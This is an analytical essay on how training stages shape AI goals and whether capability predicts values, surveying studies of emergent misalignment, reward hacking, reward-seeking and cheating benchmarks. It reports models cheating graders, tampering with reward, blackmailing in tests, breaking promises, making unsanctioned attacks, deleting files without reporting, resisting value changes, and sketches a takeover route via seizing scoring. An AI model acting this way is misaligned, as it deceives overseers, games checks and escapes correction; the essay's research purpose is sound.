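In the example with 1,000 goals, suppose that training on text puts 90 percent of the probability on the 10 good ones. If later rewards favored harmful goals by nine to one, the chance of a good goal would fall to 50 percent. The essay notes that text still substantially influences current language models even after reinforcement learning, but predicts that this influence will shrink as developers rely more on rewards.

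## What training does to an AI's goals

Developers shape a language model in stages, and each stage makes some goals more likely than others. The model first learns to predict a large amount of human writing. Its developers then train it to act like a particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. Next they give it tasks, such as programming problems, and reward the attempts that a grader marks as successful. Finally they test the model and decide whether to release it.

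Any training stage can lead to *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Researchers first showed this in small game-playing programs. In 2022, one team rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Another program, which Thorstad describes, learned to open chests with keys but also came to pursue the keys for their own sake. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

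These programs were trained only on their games, so they are poor evidence of what goals a modern language model would have. But each ended up pursuing something that had coincided with reward during training, rather than a bizarre goal. Many errors in language models follow a similar pattern.

### Learning from human text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human writing, which requires imitating many kinds of people, including patient doctors, con artists and novelists who write about murderous computers. This stage therefore gives the model a range of characters more than a single goal. As Heylighen argues, it favors recognizably human values. It can fail to instill them because the model also learns from text how AIs are expected to behave, and some of that text is about AIs behaving badly.

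In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with documents about *reward hacking* (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended). The documents only discussed reward hacking, but training on them could raise or lower how often a model cheated. Most of the change came in the first 64 steps of this training, which covered about 59 million tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers list the large volume of text as a key limitation. Ordinary training data presumably mentions reward hacking far less often, so its effect on a real model could be much weaker.

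The text a model learns from also influences what later training can do. Geodesic, a research group, has built a toy model of how a language model's starting habits affect reinforcement learning. One of its main ideas is that training may strengthen a behavior the model already shows often faster than an equally good one it rarely tries, because the frequent behavior has more chances to earn a reward. Two companies could therefore use the same graded tasks and get different results because their models began with different habits.

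### Training toward a described character

In the second stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers decide how the assistant should behave and train the model to imitate conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. Another model, known as the teacher, often writes these conversations. This stage favors goals that developers can describe and demonstrate, but the model also learns from features of the conversations that nobody noticed when choosing them.

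Engels and Nanda (2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*. Their team had already traced many of the Gemini models' safety-relevant traits to supervised fine-tuning, so they tried removing the examples that showed unwanted traits. This often worked surprisingly badly. The paper examines three traits that Gemini had picked up: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

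The date confusion and the blackmail mostly came from the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting those prompts didn't. The new answers seem to have taught the model something that the remaining examples could not.

This makes it harder to correct a model's goals by reading through its training data. But researchers could trace the blackmail to an earlier model that behaved similarly. Engels and Nanda add that if developers can get a teacher model to behave well, it should also be easier to pass that good behavior on to later models.

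### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a version fine-tuned on the same flawed code in conversations where the user wanted it for a computer security class.

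The code was the same in both cases, but an assistant that hides flaws in a user's code is probably malicious, while one that writes them for a lesson is being helpful. One hypothesis that Engels and Nanda discuss is that training pushes a model toward the kind of assistant that would have produced the examples. If the hypothesis is right, people can partly predict how the effects of narrow training will spread by asking what kind of assistant would have produced them.

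Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined the effects of learning to cheat during training, a more realistic scenario than a company deliberately training its product to hide security flaws. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models were shown some ways of cheating, either in a prompt or through invented documents, and then given reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat later misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks.

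Outsiders can't inspect Claude or the tasks that Anthropic uses, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, about 70,000 documents, and coding tasks that allowed three kinds of cheating. When the prompt described the cheats, it also asked the model not to use them. The table shows results for some of the runs in which a model learned to cheat. The last column gives the results of a test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

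| How the model learned about the cheats | Model | Average misalignment across six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, two runs | 10.1% and 14.8% | 44% and 71% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% |

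The averages combine very different results. In the worst run, the model's rate was 71 percent on the colleague test but only 3 percent on a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents alone, and the larger one became significantly less misaligned when it had both the documents and the prompt. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where cheating was impossible, so cheating can't account for all of its score.

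The UK experiment also differed from Anthropic's study in that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had found that the documents didn't cause misalignment by themselves. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating was consistent but the broader misalignment was not. Emergent misalignment is therefore a real effect, but nobody can yet predict it for a particular model.

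### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

In the third stage, the grader is often a computer program. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a simple case in which an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment for training or testing, and an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Completing the task always earns a reward, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop and ask. Companies use this kind of training because it favors skill and persistence, but it also favors anything else that tends to accompany a high score.

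A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows how this happens. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and flatters the grader in 20 of the attempts. Flattering attempts succeed 80 percent of the time and the others succeed 50 percent of the time, so there are 16 successes with flattery and 40 without. If the model learns to imitate its successes, flattery rises from 20 percent to 16/56, or about 29 percent, in one round. Nobody had to want a flattering model. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the same answer:

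change in the trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward = 0.048 / 0.56 ≈ 0.086.

The covariance is positive when the trait and the reward tend to increase together. If the model never flatters, the covariance is zero, so selection cannot make flattery more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation in a simulation and then on small language models. In the simulation, a simple program chose from a fixed list of actions and earned rewards based on how good each action was. Traits became more common if they happened to go with good actions and rarer if they went with bad ones. A trait absent at the start could not spread.

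This makes some goals much less likely than a count of all possible goals would suggest. Rewards could strengthen a wish to count sand only if the model already showed some sign of it and the wish went along with success at the tasks, as it might in a schemer. The equation's second term covers changes that don't come from selection. In a neural network, strengthening one behavior can alter others, as happens in emergent misalignment, so a new trait might still appear as a side effect.

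Training rewards cheating when the grader can't detect it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a built-in loophole. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing a model when a monitor detects cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose letting the model learn from the detected cheating, but storing what it learns in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented even some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, though they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

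### Models that aim at the grader

Rewards might give a model many separate habits, each useful for one kind of task, or the more general aim of satisfying whatever grades its work. A model with that general aim, called a *reward-seeker*, is hard to recognize because it behaves identically to a well-meaning model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader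 rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

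The researchers used fine-tuning to make the model believe the grader had a particular preference. If they had stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. Before seeing any of the documents, the late snapshot broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so it already behaved much as it did when it thought the grader cared only about finishing.

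In other experiments, the invented preferences were about trivial programming style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided more and more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its behavior changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later snapshots were just more responsive to whatever they had read.

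Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. GPT-OSS 120B shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment using published snapshots of Olmo 3 from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo's training differs from OpenAI's in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. The o3 snapshots also lacked the safety training that OpenAI would give a model before release, so the o3 result shows what rewards for ability can do by themselves, and released models may behave quite differently.

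*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the behavior they might accidentally reward is acceptable. It resembles the computer security class in Betley's experiment. A model that cheats after being told this isn't disobeying its developers, so it has less opportunity to learn to put satisfying the grader ahead of doing what they want. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere.

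Late versions of o3 did not necessarily have reward as their final goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior. They say this definition covers both models that value a high score for its own sake and models that want one for some further reason, such as avoiding changes to their goals. The same model might also think about graders when it is programming but not when it is chatting. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of cognitive patterns that particular contexts can activate and that gain or lose influence during training. A model made of these patterns could act like a reward-seeker in many situations without having a single final goal.

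### The decision to release a model

Developers also select among the models they have trained. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

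This stage favors models that behave well enough in tests to satisfy the company. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a more capable product because of how it behaves, as Pinker would expect. It is also evidence that training had failed to produce the intended behavior, even though the company was trying hard.

Selection can start before release. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the pause with Anthropic's insistence a few days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue.

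When developers decide whether to release a model, they can only screen out problems that their tests reveal. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by breaking the permitted limits. These tests should help with similar failures, but Anthropic learned what to test for from incidents that had already happened.

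How well testing filters out harmful models depends on what kind of error they have, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company trains 100 models, 20 of which have harmful goals. Its tests reject 16 of those 20 and mistakenly reject 8 of the 80 good ones. That leaves 4 harmful models among 76, or about 5 percent. Now suppose the harmful models are reward-seekers that usually recognize a test and behave well in it, so the company rejects only 4 of them, along with the same 8 good ones. Then 16 of the remaining 88 models are harmful, or about 18 percent, compared with 20 percent before testing.

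Companies also rarely discard a model that fails testing and start over. Instead, they adjust its training and test it again. Repeating this until the model passes may fix the underlying problem, or it may leave the same problem in a form the tests don't detect.

### Thorstad's doubts about the size of the errors

Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goals and that developers may not notice, but he denies that this gives much reason to expect a catastrophe. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to disempower humanity for that reason. The argument for catastrophe depends on a far worse error, such as an AI caring much too little about whether humans lose control of the world, or valuing something else so highly that it outweighs everything people would lose.

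Thorstad gives two reasons not to expect errors that large. The first concerns badly specified rewards. He argues that language models understand human morality well, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. People used to imagine that a superintelligence told to "cure cancer as quickly as possible" would give everyone tumors to experiment on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

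His second point is that errors get smaller as training gets broader. A program trained only on a game about keys and chests may learn to pursue keys for their own sake, while a model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. He says no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the kind of error that would cause a catastrophe, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

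The complaint about simple systems is now harder to sustain, because neither OpenAI's o3 nor the models behind this year's incidents are simple. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These actions are far more serious than hoarding keys, but they don't establish the models' ultimate goals.

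Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o showed that the model could recognize the right answer to a moral question. This rules out one old picture of AI failure, in which the machine takes its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. But a model can recognize what its developers want and still do something else. When the late o3 snapshot broke its promise, its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to give acceptable answers to questions like Thorstad's, so you would expect a good answer whether the model cared about people or about approval.

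### Whether broader training shrinks the errors

Broader training probably removes many errors of the keys-and-chests kind, because the wrong goal sometimes leads to a lower score and training can then correct it. For example, if a program plays some levels where extra keys add nothing to its score, training on those levels doesn't reward the habit of collecting them.

Reward-seeking may be an exception. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in every new environment, so adding environments creates no training pressure to change it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare.

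Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts in training. If they all come from one environment, a habit that works only there can be rewarded 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be rewarded at most 100 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework, which separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says they have checked it on several reinforcement learning systems. The framework too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

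This is the best reply to Thorstad's second point, but it is incomplete. Trying to do what the developers want also works across environments, so varied training favors it over local habits for the same reason. It also gets just as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the graders reward what developers intend. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the graders are wrong, or where the model finds it easier to predict a grader than to understand what people want. The danger therefore depends heavily on how good the graders are. Developers can improve them, although judging work is harder when the task is too difficult for a person to check.

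It takes further argument to show that reward-seeking would lead to catastrophe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* offers one, though it acknowledges that its analysis is speculative. It describes how "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations, might lead to human disempowerment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and bring different risks.

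One fairly clear route to disempowerment starts with a model whose goal is high scores, since it has a reason to gain control of whatever produces them. Today it might edit a grading script. A much more capable model with the same goal could try to seize the whole scoring process and keep people from taking it back, which would be catastrophic.

But a reward-seeker might be easy to satisfy. If its only goal is a perfect score, developers can provide one with very little effort, and it would have little to gain from taking over. Whether that would satisfy it depends on whether it seeks a high score on the current task, high scores for the rest of time, or something that high scores help it get. Experiments like the one on o3 can't yet distinguish these goals, which would lead to very different behavior in an AI that could take control.

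### From current errors to more capable systems

Thorstad is right that no experiment has produced an AI that cares so little about people that it would disempower them all. This is weaker evidence about future systems than it sounds, because developers have only been able to study systems that couldn't disempower everyone. But that limitation isn't evidence that future systems will be worse.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that an AI's goals will be random. The Gemini team traced blackmail to a teacher model, and o3 came to favor the party its training had rewarded it for pleasing. An even weighting over all possible goals would have predicted neither result. Someone who knows which text, examples and graders a company uses can reasonably guess how its models will go wrong, although the uneven results with Olmo and GPT-OSS show that they may badly misjudge the extent.

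Such a guess assumes that future training will resemble today's. More capable systems may receive far more reinforcement learning, on longer tasks graded by other AIs, which may weaken the influence of human text. These systems may also be better at recognizing when someone is testing them, which would make experiments like these harder to run and to trust.

The hardest case to predict is a reward-seeker that no longer has a grader. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the approval it was pursuing is then undefined, so its good behavior in training is little guide to what it will do. It might fall back on the helpful character it learned from its developers, act as if it were still being graded, or pursue a further goal that high scores had served. Researchers can test this by removing the grader from an experiment, but a sufficiently capable model may suspect that someone is still watching.

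## Whether values change with capability in existing models

Existing models provide a rough test of the independence claim, which is that knowing how capable an AI is doesn't help predict its goals. If more capable models reliably had better values, or reliably had worse ones, the claim would be false for these models.

### What a correlation could show

A correlation between capability and values wouldn't count for or against the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what agents are possible. It could help predict the values of future AIs, but mainly those built in much the same way as current ones. Almost all large language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and most developers then train them to behave well. Nobody has spent billions of dollars training a model to pursue an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. If the most capable models have similar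 values, their similar training may be the reason.

Differences between developers can also create a correlation between capability and good behavior. Suppose one company makes strong models and trains them carefully, while another makes weak models and trains them carelessly. The strong models will behave better on average, even if making a model more capable doesn't change its values at either company.

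Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so a study of many models may contain less evidence than it seems to. Suppose it covers 20 models, four from each of five companies, and the correlation between models from the same company is 0.8. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 20 models provide about as much evidence as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or roughly six, unrelated models.

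### Whether capable models have more coherent preferences

The best-known evidence of a trend comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs. To summarize a model's choices, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and assumed that

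P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y*, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The more accurately this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The formula worked better for larger models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, also had fewer cycles in their preferences. A model has a cycle if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster, and a hamster to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices produced one in less than 1 percent.

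Coherent preferences can still be terrible. If you reversed every one of a model's choices, its preferences would be just as coherent. A perfect paperclip maximizer and a saint would both do extremely well on these tests. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore evidence about whether AIs will have stable goals, one of the premises needed to forecast harm, but not about whether those goals will be good.

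Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question even the trend in coherence. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is fairly easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They had an AI write seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As the versions improve, a model with coherent preferences should never become less likely to choose them.

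They tested ten models, six of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 16 configurations. On average, a configuration passed in 59.5 percent of cases, and the scores ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show how little the scores followed capability:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
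| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Of the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one did best both with and without reasoning. A much smaller Llama model passed 60.0 percent of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with it. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

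This test is strict because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If a model had a 92 percent chance of getting each of the six steps right, and the steps were independent, it would pass only 61 percent of the time. The average score is therefore compatible with preferences that are mostly in the right order. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if its choices stay the same as an outcome improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average results barely rose from the worst version to the best.

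The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among fixed outcomes fit together, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether those preferences extend to altered outcomes. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The second study also covers few model families, and six of its 16 configurations use GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, which would hide any effect of size. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will have more coherent values.

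### What capable models prefer

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, models trained on very different text might converge on something else, and the finding may not support the idea that all superintelligences would converge on the same goals.

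Some of the preferences would also be strange in a universal morality. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

More capable models were also more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. Their support for gaining power without force showed no clear trend. But they were less willing to have their values changed, which would make mistakes harder to correct if the models acted on that preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that this result doesn't show models actively resisting changes.

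If we take these answers at face value, the independence claim is false for this group of models, because a model's capability helps predict some of its preferences. This correlation doesn't show whether more capable models have better values overall, or whether capability caused the difference, since the more capable models may also have had different safety training.

### Moral reasoning in 13 models

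In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for a link between language ability and moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about breaking a promise. Other AI models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from trying to avoid punishment to following universal ethical principles.

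About 86 percent of the models' answers sounded highly developed, at the fifth or sixth stage, compared with roughly 20 percent for humans. Every model's average was between 5 and 6, so there was little variation for capability to explain.

The researchers tried to predict each model's average stage from eight measures of its answers, such as length and sentence complexity, but no single measure reliably predicted it. With only 13 models, this analysis had little chance of finding a relationship. Eight columns of random numbers would explain, on average, two thirds (8/12) of the variation among 13 models. The real measures explained 84 percent, which is not enough above that to rule out chance. Elsewhere in the paper, two measures of the answers' density and complexity do predict higher stages, and larger models tend to score somewhat higher. The study is therefore weak evidence that capability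 and moral stage are unrelated.

This evidence also bears only indirectly on the independence claim. The eight measures describe how a model writes, not how well it plans or gets results. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons a model gives, which may not match what it would do. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral judgment without giving them that judgment, though they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove this.

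### Different kinds of good inside a model

Comparing capability with values is easier if a model keeps them separate internally, but some models don't. People can recognize that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something cruel. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models can too. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors.

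The correlation between grammar and morality ratings of the sentences was only 0.05 for people, but 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

The same model also tended to rate the monetary value of a watch or clock lower when the sentence around it described something immoral. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the model's internal activity that represented morality, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose, in the best case, from 0.20 to 0.55. This suggests that moral information had been interfering with an unrelated skill.

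Across the models tested, this confusion had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to have similar amounts of it, and it didn't appear in the answers of large proprietary models. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many ways people use words such as "good". They found it in models that hadn't yet been trained to behave like an assistant.

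The confusion in Qwen fits Garfinkel's view that abilities and goals are hard to separate, but the evidence is limited because judging that something is good is different from pursuing it. Models also separate some values better than others. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that small open models represent honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness in partly different places. Suppressing the components most closely linked to one of these values also weakened the other two.

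### How often models cheat

Models' behavior on realistic tasks is probably better evidence of their values than what they say. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often each cheated as an agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios across 11 environments. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

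The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
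| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models with the seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies also make some of the most capable models, so the low rates could equally be due to the models' capability or to the companies being better at training models not to cheat, or trying harder to. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the developer is only a rough guide to how often a model cheats.

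Comparing models from one company avoids some of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated attack against a well-defended corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. This ranks the models only on hacking ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol is far behind the other two.

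OpenAI's models didn't consistently behave better or worse as they improved at hacking. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, behaved worse than its predecessor in some tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the three Astra models at hacking, had the lowest cheating rate of all 20 models in Gray Swan's test. These results come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a company can make a more capable model behave either better or worse.

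AISI reached a similar conclusion in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compared models from several developers. Every model attempted to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, and there was no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of training have a large influence on cheating. A more capable model could still do more damage by cheating, even if it cheated no more often.

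### From conduct on tests to final goals

How often a model cheats depends on the test as well as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when models were told that specific kinds of cheating were forbidden and that any cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more when told not to.

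A few lines of text probably didn't give most of these models new final goals. They may have learned that something they had thought acceptable was against the rules, or they may have cared only about passing and decided that cheating had become a bad way to do it. The drop in cheating would look the same in both cases, but the second kind of model would be much more worrying.

Other agents can also affect whether a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on over 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. How often a model cheats when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how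 it behaves in a team.

Asking models about their conduct doesn't settle what they were trying to do. In the AISI study, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI's definition of cheating doesn't require intent to deceive, so a high cheating rate could come from carelessness, a habit picked up in training or a desire for a high score.

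Cheating on small tests is also stronger evidence of how a model will behave in serious situations than not cheating is. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses the reasonable worry that a model willing to cheat when little is at stake may do so when much more is. But a model that never cheats on small tasks could still be unsafe with large ones, because a schemer would behave well on small tasks too. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is good evidence that it will seldom cheat on tasks like Gray Swan's, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could take control of something important.

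## How costs and competition could favor some goals

Today's models behave as they do mostly because of how companies train them. In the long run, though, some goals could become rare even if training often produced them, because AIs with those goals did worse than their rivals. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which only claims that AIs with such goals are possible. A car shaped like a piano is also possible, but it would be slower than an ordinary car, cost more to make and burn more fuel.

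A goal could hold an AI back in similar ways. Pursuing it might take extra computing, so the AI would get less done with the same machines. Developers might find it harder to build an AI with that goal. Or the goal might lead the AI to spend resources on things that don't help it keep up with its rivals.

### The 95 percent standard

In December 2015, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether some goals would make an AI less efficient, after Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence in the thesis. Christiano first asked whether the thesis covered a very stupid search method with unlimited computing power, which could serve any goal by trying every possible plan. But physics probably limits how much computing power anyone can have, so he thought the version worth discussing was about efficiency.

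Yudkowsky then proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100 percent as technologically sophisticated. The maximizer would get slightly less thinking out of the same computers, but its factories and rockets would be just as good.

Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap would shrink toward zero as agents became more sophisticated. The looser standard didn't make him 99 percent confident in the thesis. A standard of only 50 percent efficiency wouldn't either, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He also pointed out that the standard has to hold for every goal, not just making paperclips.

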